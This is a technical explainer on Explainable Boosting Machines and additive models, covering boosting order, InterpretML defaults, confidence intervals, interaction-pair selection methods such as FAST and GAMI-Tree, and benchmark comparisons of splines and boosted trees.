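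Call the effect that remains unexplained 1. The first copy's tree would explain all of it, and after shrinkage it explains ν. That leaves 1 − ν for the second copy, which explains ν(1 − ν). The remainder is (1 − ν)², and the next pass repeats the same division on this smaller amount. The two contributions are therefore in the ratio 1 to 1 − ν after any number of passes, and the first copy's share is

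1 / (1 + (1 − ν)) = 1 / (2 − ν)

With ν = 1, the first copy gets everything, as it would in backfitting. Its share falls to 67% with ν = 0.5, 51.0% with ν = 0.04, and 50.3% with ν = 0.01.

A similar argument applies to features that are merely correlated. Each tree's effect on the residuals is scaled by the learning rate ν, so swapping two consecutive features changes the result of a pass by an amount proportional to ν². The number of passes grows like 1/ν, so the differences add up to at most an amount proportional to ν, which approaches zero as the learning rate does. This is not quite a proof, because a small change in the residuals can occasionally move a tree's cut. As a further precaution, InterpretML has shuffled the feature order separately for each model it averages since August 2024.

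### Greedy boosting and close copies

At each step, ordinary gradient boosting compares the gains of all the features and fits the next tree on the one with the largest gain, instead of rotating through them. In the four-case example, the first gain is 16 for x1 and 4 for x2, so this greedy boosting would start with x1.

Greedy and cyclic boosting can treat correlated features very differently. Suppose two features take the values −1 and 1 equally often and agree in 95% of cases, and the outcome equals the first one exactly. Greedy boosting puts the entire effect on the first feature, because it always has the larger gain. After 200 passes of cyclic boosting with a learning rate of 0.01, the contributions are about ±0.58 for the first feature and ±0.40 for the second, and the model explains 97% of the variance. After 1,000 passes, the contributions are ±0.82 and ±0.18. Cyclic boosting eventually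 puts the entire effect on the first feature too, but on noisy data early stopping would probably end the fit long before that, while the effect is still spread over both.

Greedy boosting is right in this example because the outcome depends on only one feature. If the two features are very close copies, such as two readings of the same blood pressure, greedy boosting can give nearly all of the effect to one of them because of a chance difference in the sample. The other feature's graph is then almost flat, although that feature would have predicted the outcome equally well. Chang and colleagues built a greedy version of the EBM, EBM-BF (for "best first"), to study how this tendency affects the graphs.

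The current EBM is no longer purely cyclic. In *Some hyperparameter questions* on GitHub, an InterpretML maintainer explains that purely cyclic boosting overfitted some features while underfitting others, which apparently caused some of the jaggedness in EBM graphs. The software now alternates between two kinds of round. In the first, it sweeps through all the features and computes their gains. In the second, it ranks the features by gain and repeatedly boosts whichever is at the top. Recomputing every gain after every tree would take a lot of computation, but because the steps are small, slightly outdated gains are still a good guide.

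With the current default ratio of 10, a dataset of 100 features gets 1,000 greedy steps after each sweep. By default, the software uses the sweep only to refresh the gains and discards its trees. Exact copies of a feature should still share their effect, because a copy that has not had a tree recently keeps its older, higher gain and soon rises to the top of the ranking, but the derivation of 1/(2 − ν) no longer applies. InterpretML made greedy steps a default in February 2024 and warns that they may change the graphs, so earlier studies describe a different fitting method. Setting greedy_ratio to 0 restores the rotation.

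### Early stopping and bags

Boosting has no roughness penalty. The flexibility of its curves is limited mainly by the number of trees, which the software chooses with validation data. Lou and colleagues split the training set into five parts, trained on four until the error on the fifth stopped improving, and repeated this five times. They then retrained on all the data for the average number of passes. InterpretML instead holds out 15% of the cases and stops after 100 rounds without real improvement.

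An EBM can also use bagging at two levels, as *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (Bosschieter, Xu and colleagues, 2023) explains. Within each step, inner bagging fits a tree to each of several random subsets of the cases and adds the average of these trees to the curve. Outer bagging repeats the entire fit on different random subsets and averages the finished models. Since every model is a set of lookup tables, the average is one too, and the reader still sees one curve per feature. Bosschieter and colleagues used 25 bags of each kind to predict complications of pregnancy, so every pass fitted 625 trees per feature.

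Averaging also changes the best time to stop training. Because averaging removes much of the variance, each model can overfit slightly to reduce its bias. InterpretML therefore allows a negative stopping tolerance, which lets each model train longer.

The software stores the height of every bin in every outer bag, and the standard deviation across bags gives the error bars on the graphs. These bars probably understate how much a curve would change with an entirely new sample. In InterpretML, the outer bags differ in which 15% of the cases they hold out, so any two share most of their training data. For a simple average, the spread across such subsets is only √(0.15/0.85), or 0.42, of the usual standard error. The factor will be different for boosted curves, which are less stable than averages.

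### Smoothing rounds

Choosing cuts greedily works well for finding sharp thresholds but poorly for drawing smooth curves, because the same cut can be chosen many times in a row, leaving a large jump in the graph. To address this, InterpretML begins with smoothing rounds, in which the trees cut at random places. Its *Smoothing EBMs* describes these rounds as a way to set up a smooth baseline before the usual search for the best cut begins.

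The six-point step from the spline section, (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), shows the effect. After subtraction of the average, the best cut gives a tree with heights

(−0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)

If the cut instead falls at random between any two neighbouring points, the average tree is

(−0.37, −0.25, −0.10, 0.10, 0.25, 0.37)

which is a ramp. The later rounds can still sharpen it into a step if the data support one. On a smooth relation the ramp is already close to the truth, and little remains for the later rounds to do.

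InterpretML demonstrates the method by fitting an EBM to 40,000 artificial cases generated from known functions, including a cosine, a square wave and a sawtooth. The graphs recover these shapes well, but the demonstration uses 5,000 smoothing rounds, ten times the default for numerical outcomes, and an extra penalty on the trees. It shows what the method can do with plentiful data, and users should not expect the same results from the default settings.

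### Current defaults

The defaults have changed often, and the Python and R versions of the package now differ. The Python figures below come from InterpretML's *Hyperparameters*, and the R figures from *Package {interpret}* (Jenkins, Nori and colleagues, 2026).

| Setting | Python, yes-or-no outcome | Python, numerical outcome | R, yes-or-no outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bins per feature, at most | 1,024 | 1,024 | 255 |
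| Leaves per tree, at most | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Learning rate | 0.015 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Smoothing rounds | 75 | 500 | no such option |
| Greedy steps per sweep step | 10 | 10 | no such option |
| Outer bags | 14 | 14 | 16 |
| Inner bags | none | none | none |
| Validation share | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Rounds without improvement before stopping | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Rounds, at most | 50,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 |

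In 2019, Nori and colleagues recommended 100 inner bags, 100 outer bags, 5,000 passes and a learning rate of 0.01 for the best accuracy and interpretability. These settings can produce up to 50 million trees per feature. According to InterpretML's current guidance, using more than 14 outer bags has no observable benefit. Using 20 inner bags can still improve accuracy a little, but fitting takes about 20 times as long. Using only a few is usually worse than using none, because each tree is trained on only part of the data and averaging so few trees doesn't make up for it.

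The advice on leaves has also reversed. The maintainer who explained greedy boosting on GitHub considered three leaves best on most datasets and two "pretty bad". But the default for yes-or-no outcomes has been two since March 2025, and InterpretML's guidance now suggests three mainly for data with categories or many sharp transitions. It still describes the number of leaves as the most important setting to tune. Release notes for version 0.7.7, *github interpretml/interpret v0.7.7* (2026), list faster predictions but no change to the fitting method. Reports of EBM results should give the version and the language, since "default settings" can mean quite different models.

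### XGBoost with one split per tree

XGBoost, a popular package for boosted trees, normally grows trees with several levels. Such a tree can split on age and then, among the older patients only, on blood pressure, so it can model an interaction between the two. If each tree makes only one split, it uses only one feature, and the sum of all the trees is an additive model. Adding up the trees that use the same feature gives the curve for that feature.

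For example, suppose three trees add 0.3 above age 50, 0.4 above age 70 and 0.2 above a blood pressure of 140, and otherwise add nothing. The age curve is then 0 up to 50, 0.3 between 50 and 70, and 0.7 beyond that. The blood-pressure curve has a single step of 0.2. Nothing about the model's form distinguishes it from an EBM. (An EBM's trees can have three leaves and stay additive because both of their cuts must be on the same feature.)

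Chang and colleagues used XGBoost in this way, with bagging, as one of their additive models. Because XGBoost chooses features greedily, they also made a version called XGB-L2, in which each tree can use only one randomly drawn feature. Over many trees, this spreads the effect evenly between two identical features, much as cycling through the features would. They were surprised that the curves from XGBoost and the EBM could look quite different, although both models consist of boosted trees.

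### Confidence intervals without refitting

Standard boosted trees have no formula for confidence bands like the one for splines, because they use the outcomes to choose their cuts and the result depends on when the boosting stops. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty is to refit the model on many resamples, which is slow and has little theory behind it. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) change the boosting so that a formula exists.

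Their main change is to replace the sum of the trees with a moving average, a technique known as Boulevard regularization. If t_b is the tree for a feature in round b, the curve becomes

f_b = ((b − 1)/b)·f_(b−1) + (λ/b)·t_b

where λ is the learning rate. After b rounds, the curve is λ times the average of all its trees so far.

In the four-case example, λ = 1 and the trees for both features are fitted at the same time. The first trees are ±2 for x1 and ±1 for x2, which fit the data exactly. The residuals are then zero, so the second trees are zero and the averages fall to ±1 and ±0.5. This leaves half of each effect unexplained, so the third trees are ±1 and ±0.5. These equal the current averages, so nothing changes from then on. In general, the curves settle at λ/(1 + λ) of the true effect, and multiplying them by (1 + λ)/λ corrects this. Here the factor is 2, which gives the correct ±2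 and ±1.

Because the curves converge, users don't have to choose when to stop training. In two tests, one on a sine curve and one on diabetes data, the method did not overfit as the rounds continued, whereas ordinary gradient boosting soon did.

Fang and colleagues prove that the limit is a kernel ridge regression for each feature. The kernel version of ridge regression predicts from the similarity between cases. Here, two cases are similar on a feature if the trees for that feature often put them in the same leaf. The important consequence is that the curve at any value x is, as with splines, a weighted sum of the outcomes,

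f̂(x) = Σ ri(x)·yi

with weights ri(x) that do not depend on the noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the standard error of f̂(x) is σ·‖r(x)‖, where ‖r(x)‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, and the curve and the interval both get the same rescaling. If the weights were spread evenly over 100 cases, for instance, each would be 0.01 and ‖r(x)‖ would be 0.1. With σ = 2 the interval would be ±0.39 before rescaling. The software can compute the weights from the bins, so the cost of an interval does not grow with the number of cases.

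The proof requires several assumptions:

- The true relation is additive, and none of its curves has an infinitely steep section. The noise has the same variance everywhere.
- The places where the trees cut are independent of the outcomes that set the leaf heights. One can arrange this by using separate data for the heights. After an initial period, the trees' structure must also stop adapting to the residuals.
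- As the sample grows, the leaves become narrower but contain more and more cases.
- For the parallel version with λ near 1, the features do not overlap in what they can explain.

The last assumption is strong, as Fang and colleagues admit. It fails, for example, when two features are identical. Both trees then fit the full residual in every round, so the curves together settle at two-thirds of the true effect instead of half, and doubling them overstates the effect by a third. A very small learning rate, one divided by the number of features, avoids this but loses the speed gained from fitting the trees in parallel.

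A second version therefore computes the residual for each feature without subtracting that feature's own curve, as in backfitting. It needs no rescaling and tolerates some overlap between features. But the overlap permitted between any two features shrinks as the number of features grows, and with 127 features it is below 1%. Both versions apply only to numerical outcomes so far, and neither includes pairwise terms.

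In simulations with four features and 2,000 cases, the intervals for the overall prediction contained the true value about as often as they should. A second experiment, with 1,000 cases and 5 to 20 correlated features, compared the backfitting-like version with an EBM refitted on 250 resamples. Coverage at the 95% level was 95% for the new method at every size and 29% to 51% for the resampled EBM. The other figures suggest that this gap arose because coverage was measured against single noisy outcomes. The EBM's error rose only from 0.51 with 5 features to 0.58 with 20, so most of it must be noise in the outcomes, which no model can predict. The new method's intervals are also almost exactly as wide as intervals for single noisy outcomes should be. The resampled intervals cover only the uncertainty in the model, so they would miss most single outcomes even if they were perfect. The comparison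 therefore gives little reason to think that resampling puts the wrong error bars on the curves.

In the same experiment, the new method was clearly less accurate than the EBM, with an RMSE of 0.66 with 5 features and 1.00 with 20. On real data the loss of accuracy was smaller or absent. The RMSE was 0.151 for bankruptcies in Taiwan, against 0.153 for a standard EBM, and 0.140 against 0.135 for crime in American communities. On a dataset of results from the video game Dota 2, the published figures are 0.142 and 0.013, but this gap is so out of line with the others that one figure may be a misprint. Coverage on these datasets was close to 95%, but this can only refer to intervals for the outcomes, because the true curves are unknown. The evidence that the intervals for single curves are right comes from the theory and from simulations in which the true curves were known.

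## Adding pairs of features

An additive model can miss an interaction completely, whether its curves are splines or boosted trees. One example is a dataset of nine cases, one for each combination of two features that can be −1, 0 or 1, where the outcome is the product x1·x2.

| | x2 = −1 | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| x1 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 = 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

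Every row and every column averages zero. The best curve for each feature is therefore flat, and the additive model predicts 0 for all nine cases. In 2013 Lou and colleagues proposed adding functions of two features:

g(E[y]) = β0 + Σ fi(xi) + Σ fij(xi, xj)

They called this a GA²M, for generalized additive model plus interactions. The second sum covers only the chosen pairs. Each fij is a surface that can be drawn as a heat map, with a feature on each axis and colour showing the contribution. In the example, the heat map is the table itself. A prediction is still a sum of numbers from lookup tables, with one extra number per pair.

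Heat maps make the effects of single features harder to read. In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, the age curve runs from about −0.25 to 0.35 in log-odds, and the colour scale of the heat map for age and cancer runs from −0.2 to 0.5. Age also appears in a heat map with respiration rate. A reader who looks only at the age curve could therefore badly misjudge how age affects the model's prediction for a particular patient.

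The division between curves and heat maps is also partly arbitrary. The first section split the product x2·x3 into an additive part and an interaction. A model makes the same predictions whether its heat map contains the whole product, beside two flat curves, or only the interaction, beside two sloping curves. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) found in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that graphs of the same model can even contradict each other for this reason. Their remedy, purification, moves everything that a single feature can express from the heat maps into the curves.

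### Ranking pairs with FAST

A dataset with n features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 1,035 for the 46 features of the pneumonia data and about 12.5 million for 5,000 features. Fitting a proper surface to each would take too long. Lou and colleagues therefore developed FAST, which scores every pair with a very crude surface:

1. Fit the single-feature model and compute its residuals.
2. For a given pair, place one cut on each feature. The two cuts divide the cases into four quadrants.
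3. Predict the average residual in each quadrant and compute the residual sum of squares (RSS), the squared error that remains.
4. Try every combination of cuts and keep the lowest RSS as the pair's score.
5. Rank all the pairs by score, lowest first.

If quadrant r contains n_r cases whose residuals sum to S_r, then

RSS = Σ ri² − Σ S_r²/n_r

where the first sum runs over the cases and the second over the quadrants. In the nine-case example the residuals equal the outcomes, and their squares sum to 4. With a cut between −1 and 0 on both features, the quadrants contain 1, 2, 2 and 4 cases, and their sums are 1, −1, −1 and 1. The RSS is 4 − (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 1.75, so even this crude surface removes 56% of the squared error.

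*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) describes FAST as effective when the interacting features have moderate effects of their own. The score does not require these effects, since neither feature in the example has any effect alone. A more serious limitation is that the interaction must keep the same sign over large areas. If it alternates rapidly, positive and negative residuals cancel within each quadrant, and the pair appears not to interact.

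### The cost of scoring a pair

A naive program would read all the data again for every combination of cuts. Lou and colleagues avoid this with cumulative histograms. They sort each feature into b bins, and one pass over the N cases fills a b-by-b table with the sum of the residuals in each cell. Let A(p, q) be the total of the cells in the first p rows and first q columns. Then

A(p, q) = A(p − 1, q) + (sum of the first q cells in row p)

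so the program can fill in all the values of A row by row, with a couple of additions for each. A(p, q) is the residual sum of one quadrant when the cuts come after row p and column q. The other three follow by subtraction:

- first p rows, remaining columns: R(p) − A(p, q)
- remaining rows, first q columns: C(q) − A(p, q)
- remaining rows and columns: T − R(p) − C(q) + A(p, q)

Here R(p) is the total of the first p rows, C(q) is the total of the first q columns, and T is the total of the whole table. In the example all three are zero, so the single corner value of 1 gives the other sums, −1, −1 and 1.

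A second table does the same for the number of cases. Each combination of cuts then takes a fixed number of operations, and there are about b² combinations. The computing time per pair therefore grows in proportion to b² + N, written O(b² + N). With 10,000 cases and 8 bins there are 49 combinations, so the naive method would read 490,000 cases per pair, while FAST reads 10,000.

### The two-stage fit

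Ideally, one would add the best pair, refit the entire model, rank the remaining pairs again and repeat until the error stopped falling, but this is too slow on large datasets. Lou and colleagues instead fit all the single-feature curves first, by boosting, and freeze them. They then rank the pairs once with FAST and boost surfaces for the top K pairs on the residuals.

Once the curves have converged, no single cut on one feature reduces the error, so an ordinary decision tree, which chooses its cuts one at a time, would start this second stage with a more or less random cut. Lou and colleagues instead try every position for a cut on one feature and, for each position, find the best cut on the other feature separately on either side. They repeat the search with the features swapped and keep the better result. The tables from FAST make this search quick as well.

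After fitting, the standard deviation of a term's contributions, √E[fij²], measures its importance. The same formula works for curves, so users can rank curves and heat maps in one list. For a straight line on a standardized feature, the formula gives the absolute value of the slope.

### The 2013 experiments

Lou and colleagues compared GA²Ms with plain GAMs and random forests on ten datasets, training on 80% of each and testing on the rest. The table gives each model's error divided by the plain GAM's error, using RMSE for numerical outcomes and the error rate for yes-or-no outcomes.

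| Dataset | Outcome | Pairs in the model | GA²M | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | number | all | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CompAct | number | all | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Pole | number | 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| CalHousing | number | all | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| MSLR10k | number | 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| *Average* | number | | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Spambase | yes or no | 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gisette | yes or no | 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
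| Magic | yes or no | all | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Letter | yes or no | all | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Physics | yes or no | 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| *Average* | yes or no | | 0.81 | 0.79 |

On average, adding pairs closed nearly all of the gap to random forests, and on Pole, Gisette and Physics the GA²M was more accurate. Lou and colleagues suggest that functions of many features are hard to estimate from limited data, so restricting a model to pairs can reduce variance by more than it adds bias. Much of the average improvement came from Pole and Letter. On Letter, adding pairs cut the error rate from 17.84% to 8.62%, compared with 6.16% for random forests. Without these two datasets, the averages for GA²Ms would be 0.93 and 0.90.

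The experiments provide less evidence about FAST itself. On half of the datasets the model included every pair, so no selection was needed. On Pole, which has only about 1,100 pairs, adding 1,000 random ones reduced the RMSE from 21.62 to 11.37, compared with 10.59 with FAST. Gisette, with 12.5 million pairs, is a harder test. Its error rate was 3.95% without pairs, 3.53% with random pairs, 3.08% with pairs of the strongest single features and 2.91% with FAST. These results favour FAST, but the standard deviations were around 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points.

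Allowing 1,000 pairs also makes these models harder to call intelligible, because nobody will study 1,000 heat maps. Lou and colleagues found that surplus pairs did little harm to accuracy, and they did not search for the smallest number that would be enough. For MSLR10k, a dataset on ranking search results, they printed the ten strongest curves and the ten strongest heat maps, a readable selection from a much larger model.

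Later models tend to include fewer pairs. Caruana and colleagues chose the number by cross-validation and needed only 10 for pneumonia. Adding pairs raised the AUC slightly, from 0.8542 to 0.8576 for pneumonia and from 0.7795 to 0.7833 for hospital readmission. By default, InterpretML now includes three pairs per feature for yes-or-no outcomes and five for numerical ones, so the 46 pneumonia features would get 138 heat maps. According to its guidance, 25 to 50 pairs per feature give the best accuracy on numerical outcomes, but this is usually too many to interpret. The suggested approach is to start with more pairs than one wants and then drop the weakest.

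### How reliably FAST finds true pairs

Lou and colleagues checked the rankings on 10,000 cases generated from a known formula with ten features and 11 interacting pairs. FAST ranked ten of the true pairs at the top. It ranked the last one, x8 and x10, below a false pair because the false pair's pattern was as strong as the true one's in heat maps of the residuals.

Two slower methods ranked all 11 correctly. One fits a spline model with every pair and tests each pair for statistical significance. The other, Grove, measures how much accuracy a powerful tree model loses when it is prevented from using a given interaction. Grove took almost a week. FAST took about 10 seconds including building the additive model, and the ranking took less than one second.

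Random test functions gave more mixed results. With 10 features and a million cases, FAST nearly always ranked every true pair above every false one. With 100 features, and so 4,950 pairs, it needed at least a million cases to reach an average precision above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect ranking. It did poorly when there were fewer cases than pairs, so it is least dependable on data with many features and few cases, such as a medical study with hundreds of measurements on each of a few hundred patients. About 8 bins per feature worked best, since fewer bins can miss an interaction and more bins make it easier to mistake noise for one.

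### Spurious pairs

Because FAST examines each pair in isolation, it can detect false interactions when features are correlated. If x3 closely follows x2, a real interaction between x1 and x2 also makes x1 and x3 appear to interact. Lou and colleagues reply that boosting can correct this afterwards. They took the same known formula and made x6, which has no effect, correlate with x1, at 0.5 in one dataset and 0.95 in another. They then boosted the 20 pairs that FAST ranked highest. These included the false pair of x2 and x6, only because it resembled x1 and x2, but its weight shrank quickly as boosting continued. This is probably the same mechanism that gradually separated two correlated features under cyclic boosting.

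This can work only if the true pair is also on the list. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models*, simulated data with eight true interactions and a correlation of 0.5 between features. With room for ten pairs, FAST missed two of the weaker true ones because it filled the remaining places with proxies for the six stronger ones.

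Correlation also weakens the signal that FAST looks for. Suppose x1 and x2 are normally distributed with mean zero and correlation ρ. The best single-feature curves then capture a share

4ρ² / (1 + ρ²)²

of the variance of x1·x2. The share is zero without correlation but 64% at ρ = 0.5, which leaves only 36% in the residuals.

Freezing the curves causes a further problem when other features are correlated with the interacting ones. In one simulation by Hu and colleagues, the EBM gave a U-shaped curve to x18, a feature with no effect on the outcome, because the curve had absorbed part of an interaction between other features. The second stage could not change this curve.

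### GAMI-Tree

Hu and colleagues designed GAMI-Tree to fix both problems. Its filter replaces the four flat quadrants with a small tree that splits on one feature and fits a spline to the other in each leaf. It fits two such trees per pair, swapping the features' roles, and scores the pair by the smaller error. The algorithm repeats the whole sequence of fitting curves, filtering pairs and fitting the selected pairs for up to five rounds. In the second round, x18 received a curve that nearly cancelled its first one. The filter also found the two missing pairs, because the stronger interactions no longer left residuals that stand-ins could explain.

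Hu, Nair and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework*, repeated the comparison on ten random splits of each dataset. The table shows the average squared error on test data for simulations with 50,000 cases. Noise alone contributes 0.25, so no model can be expected to do better.

| Interactions in the data | Correlation | EBM | GAMI-Tree | XGBoost |
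|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 simple products | 0 | 0.320 | 0.307 | 0.528 |
| 45 simple products | 0.5 | 0.891 | 0.318 | 0.658 |
| 8 pairs of various shapes | 0 | 0.293 | 0.269 | 0.396 |
| 8 pairs of various shapes | 0.5 | 0.413 | 0.275 | 0.456 |
| 4 pairs, two with sine waves | 0 | 0.321 | 0.278 | 0.441 |
| 4 pairs, two with sine waves | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.286 | 0.476 |
| pairs and three-way interactions | 0 | 0.685 | 0.603 | 0.497 |
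| pairs and three-way interactions | 0.5 | 0.953 | 0.372 | 0.603 |

The EBM is about as accurate as GAMI-Tree when the features are uncorrelated and much less accurate when they are correlated, for reasons that differ between datasets. On the data with 45 products, both methods found every true pair, so the filter cannot explain the gap. In the 2022 experiments, GAMI-Tree's error on the correlated version of these data was 0.609 after one round and 0.317 after all rounds, against 0.900 for the EBM, so repetition accounts for about half of the difference. On the data with sine waves, GAMI-Tree's error was already 0.289 after one round, against 0.501 for the EBM. FAST had missed both sine-shaped pairs, whose high and low values largely cancel within a quadrant.

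The advantage is much smaller outside these simulations. On hourly bicycle rentals, the squared error was 0.103 for GAMI-Tree, 0.107 for the EBM and 0.099 for XGBoost. For predicting trouble with home mortgages, the 2023 average AUCs were 0.856, 0.853 and 0.861, with standard deviations of 0.003. Simulated yes-or-no outcomes also gave nearly equal AUCs. *Monotone Tree-Based GAMI Models by Adapting XGBoost* (2023) also says that FAST "works reasonably well in general", although model-based trees capture interactions better.

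The choice of pairs can matter to a reader even when accuracy hardly changes. On the mortgage data, FAST selected several pairs involving late delinquency, a status that applied to only 0.2% of the loans. It did not select the interaction between unemployment and credit score, which GAMI-Tree ranked among its top four. Hu and colleagues consider that interaction sensible, based on experience with such loans. The better filter also runs quickly. With 50 features and 10 to 20 parallel threads, it took about 2 seconds on 100,000 rows and 52 to 75 seconds on 10 million.

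### Taking pairs from a foundation model

Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, use a black box to select the interactions. Their method, TabDistill, uses TabPFN, a neural network that was trained on synthetic tables and can predict for a new table without further training. A separate tool, SPEX, hides different combinations of a case's features from TabPFN and infers from the changes in its prediction which features act jointly. TabDistill counts how often each interaction is found across all cases and passes the most frequent ones to an EBM, which makes the final predictions without TabPFN.

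Jia and colleagues tested this on 35 datasets with numerical outcomes and 44 with classes to predict, all with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than 10 features. They ranked nine methods by accuracy, with 1 as the best. On absolute error for numerical outcomes, TabDistill had an average rank of 3.52 and FAST 4.64. On the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, the average ranks were 3.05 and 3.81. Seven of the nine methods were variants of TabDistill, so a strength they share could place several of them ahead of FAST at once.

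The advantage was greatest when the model could include only one interaction, with average ranks of 1.82 and 3.56 on absolute error. With eight interactions, the ranks were 4.23 and 4.91. FAST was slightly ahead on AUC with five and six interactions. This makes sense because a table with nine features has only 36 pairs, so a longer list is likely to include the important ones regardless of how they are chosen.

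TabDistill can also select interactions among three or more features, which FAST cannot, so part of its advantage may come from terms that no single heat map can show. When it was used to predict the prices of 1,538 used Fiat 500 cars, five of its ten interactions involved three or more features, including one of model, age, latitude and longitude. The average absolute error was 536.1, 0.7% lower than the 540.0 with FAST, but the graphs are much harder to read. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the method repeats any mistakes TabPFN makes about interactions and needs a lot of computation on large datasets.

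### Simpler heat maps

Choosing fewer or better pairs does not help if each heat map is itself unreadable. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that heat maps from EBMs and similar models have such irregular contours that a practitioner cannot check them against what is known about the subject. InterpretML's default of 64 bins per feature allows 4,096 separate values in one heat map. In Koike's bivariate additive model (BAM), every term is a single smooth hill or valley:

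f(xi, xj) = a·exp(−½(h1²/λ1 + h2²/λ2))

Here a is the height, negative for a valley, and h1 and h2 are distances from the centre along two perpendicular axes, which may be tilted. Each λ sets the width along one axis and can differ between the two sides of the centre. Each term therefore has eight numbers: one height, two coordinates for the centre, one angle and four widths. The model has no separate single-feature curves, although a term can become one if training assigns it the same feature twice. The model learns which pair each term uses by starting from a weighted mixture of all the features and gradually forcing the weights onto one feature per axis.

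A model of survival on the Titanic needs three terms. The first raises the predicted chance of survival for women in first class, the second lowers it for adults in third class, and the third raises it by a smaller amount for women travelling without siblings or a spouse. For one passenger, the terms contribute 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. Adding these to the intercept of −0.010 gives log-odds of −1.92, or a survival probability of about 0.13.

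Koike compared BAMs of 15 terms with EBMs on six datasets. On bicycle rentals, the RMSE was 65.99 for BAM, 99.84 for an EBM without pairs and 49.43 for an EBM with pairs. The EBM with pairs had 13 curves and 65 heat maps, so BAM achieved two-thirds of the improvement over the EBM without pairs using about a fifth of the graphs. On Californian house prices, BAM's RMSE was 0.589, worse than the EBM's 0.550 without pairs and 0.462 with them. BAM had the highest AUC of the three on the Titanic data, 0.869 against 0.865 for the EBM with pairs, but the standard deviations were about 0.04. It did worse than the EBM without pairs on the other three datasets, and on diabetes its AUC of 0.824 was no better than logistic regression's 0.825.

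Koike argues for readability by comparing the plots, but reports no experiment on whether people find more errors in them. A smooth hill is easy to describe, but it would hide a sharp threshold or a small group of unusual patients, which an auditor might be looking for. When several hills overlap on the same feature, a reader also has to add them up to see its effect.

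## Whether splines or boosted trees predict better

Splines should predict better where the true curves are smooth, and boosted trees where the curves have sharp thresholds. The first large test on real data is the 2012 study by Lou and colleagues. They had a stake in the result, because the study also proposed the boosted bagged trees that later became the EBM. They fitted the splines with Wood's mgcv.

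### The 2012 experiment

The study used 12 datasets with 1,030 to 50,000 rows and fewer than 100 features. Six have numerical outcomes, scored by RMSE, and six have yes-or-no outcomes, scored by error rate. The averages exclude one of the numerical datasets, which is synthetic. All scores come from five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four.

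Lou and colleagues compared combinations of curve type and fitting method. They fitted splines by penalized least squares (P-IRLS for yes-or-no outcomes), by backfitting and by boosting. They fitted trees of various sizes by backfitting and by boosting, with and without bagging. None of the additive models had pairwise terms. To average over datasets with different units, they divided each error by the error of the penalized splines on the same dataset.

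| Model | Numerical outcomes | Yes-or-no outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 1.68 | 1.22 |
| Splines, penalized least squares | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Splines, backfitting | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Splines, boosting | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Boosted trees, 2 leaves | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Boosted trees, 16 leaves | 1.36 | 0.98 |
| Boosted bagged trees, 2 leaves | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Boosted bagged trees, 16 leaves | 1.09 | 0.97 |
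| Boosted bagged trees, tuned number of leaves | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Random forests | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The best trees had 5% and 6% less error than splines, a small gain next to the step from straight lines to curves. (The 0.88 for random forests appears to omit one dataset, Music. With it, the published errors average 0.91.)

The fitting method made almost no difference to splines, so boosting alone does not explain the advantage of trees. Tree size mattered much more. On numerical outcomes, going from 2 leaves to 16 without bagging raised the average error from 0.98 to 1.36, an increase several times the gap between splines and the best trees.

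The table includes so many versions of the tree method that one could look best by luck. The tuned version guards against this by choosing the number of leaves for each dataset from the error on validation data, without using the test set. It usually chose two, three or four. The splines were not tuned this way. The software chose their smoothing parameters, but Lou and colleagues report no search over the number of basis functions, which also limits how far a curve can bend.

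### The results by dataset

The next table gives the errors behind the averages. The first five rows are RMSEs and the other six are error rates in percent. "Trees" means boosted bagged trees with a tuned number of leaves.

| Dataset | Rows | Linear or logistic | Splines | Trees | Trees ÷ splines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 1,030 | 10.43 | 5.67 | 4.89 | 0.86 |
| Wine | 4,898 | 7.55 | 7.25 | 7.00 | 0.97 |
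| Delta | 7,192 | 5.68 | 5.67 | 5.65 | 1.00 |
| CompAct | 8,192 | 9.72 | 2.81 | 2.59 | 0.92 |
| Music | 50,000 | 9.61 | 9.27 | 9.42 | 1.02 |
| Spambase | 4,601 | 7.67 | 6.43 | 4.78 | 0.74 |
| Insurance | 9,823 | 6.11 | 6.11 | 5.95 | 0.97 |
| Magic | 19,020 | 20.99 | 14.53 | 14.31 | 0.98 |
| Letter | 20,000 | 27.54 | 17.47 | 17.21 | 0.99 |
| Adult | 46,033 | 16.04 | 15.00 | 14.58 | 0.97 |
| Physics | 50,000 | 29.24 | 29.04 | 28.62 | 0.99 |

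Boosted trees had lower error than splines on ten of the eleven datasets, but the median reduction was under 3%. The reduction exceeded 5% only on Concrete, CompAct and Spambase. Without Spambase, the average for yes-or-no outcomes would be 0.98 instead of 0.94. On Magic, Letter and Physics, the difference is about as large as the standard deviation across the five folds.

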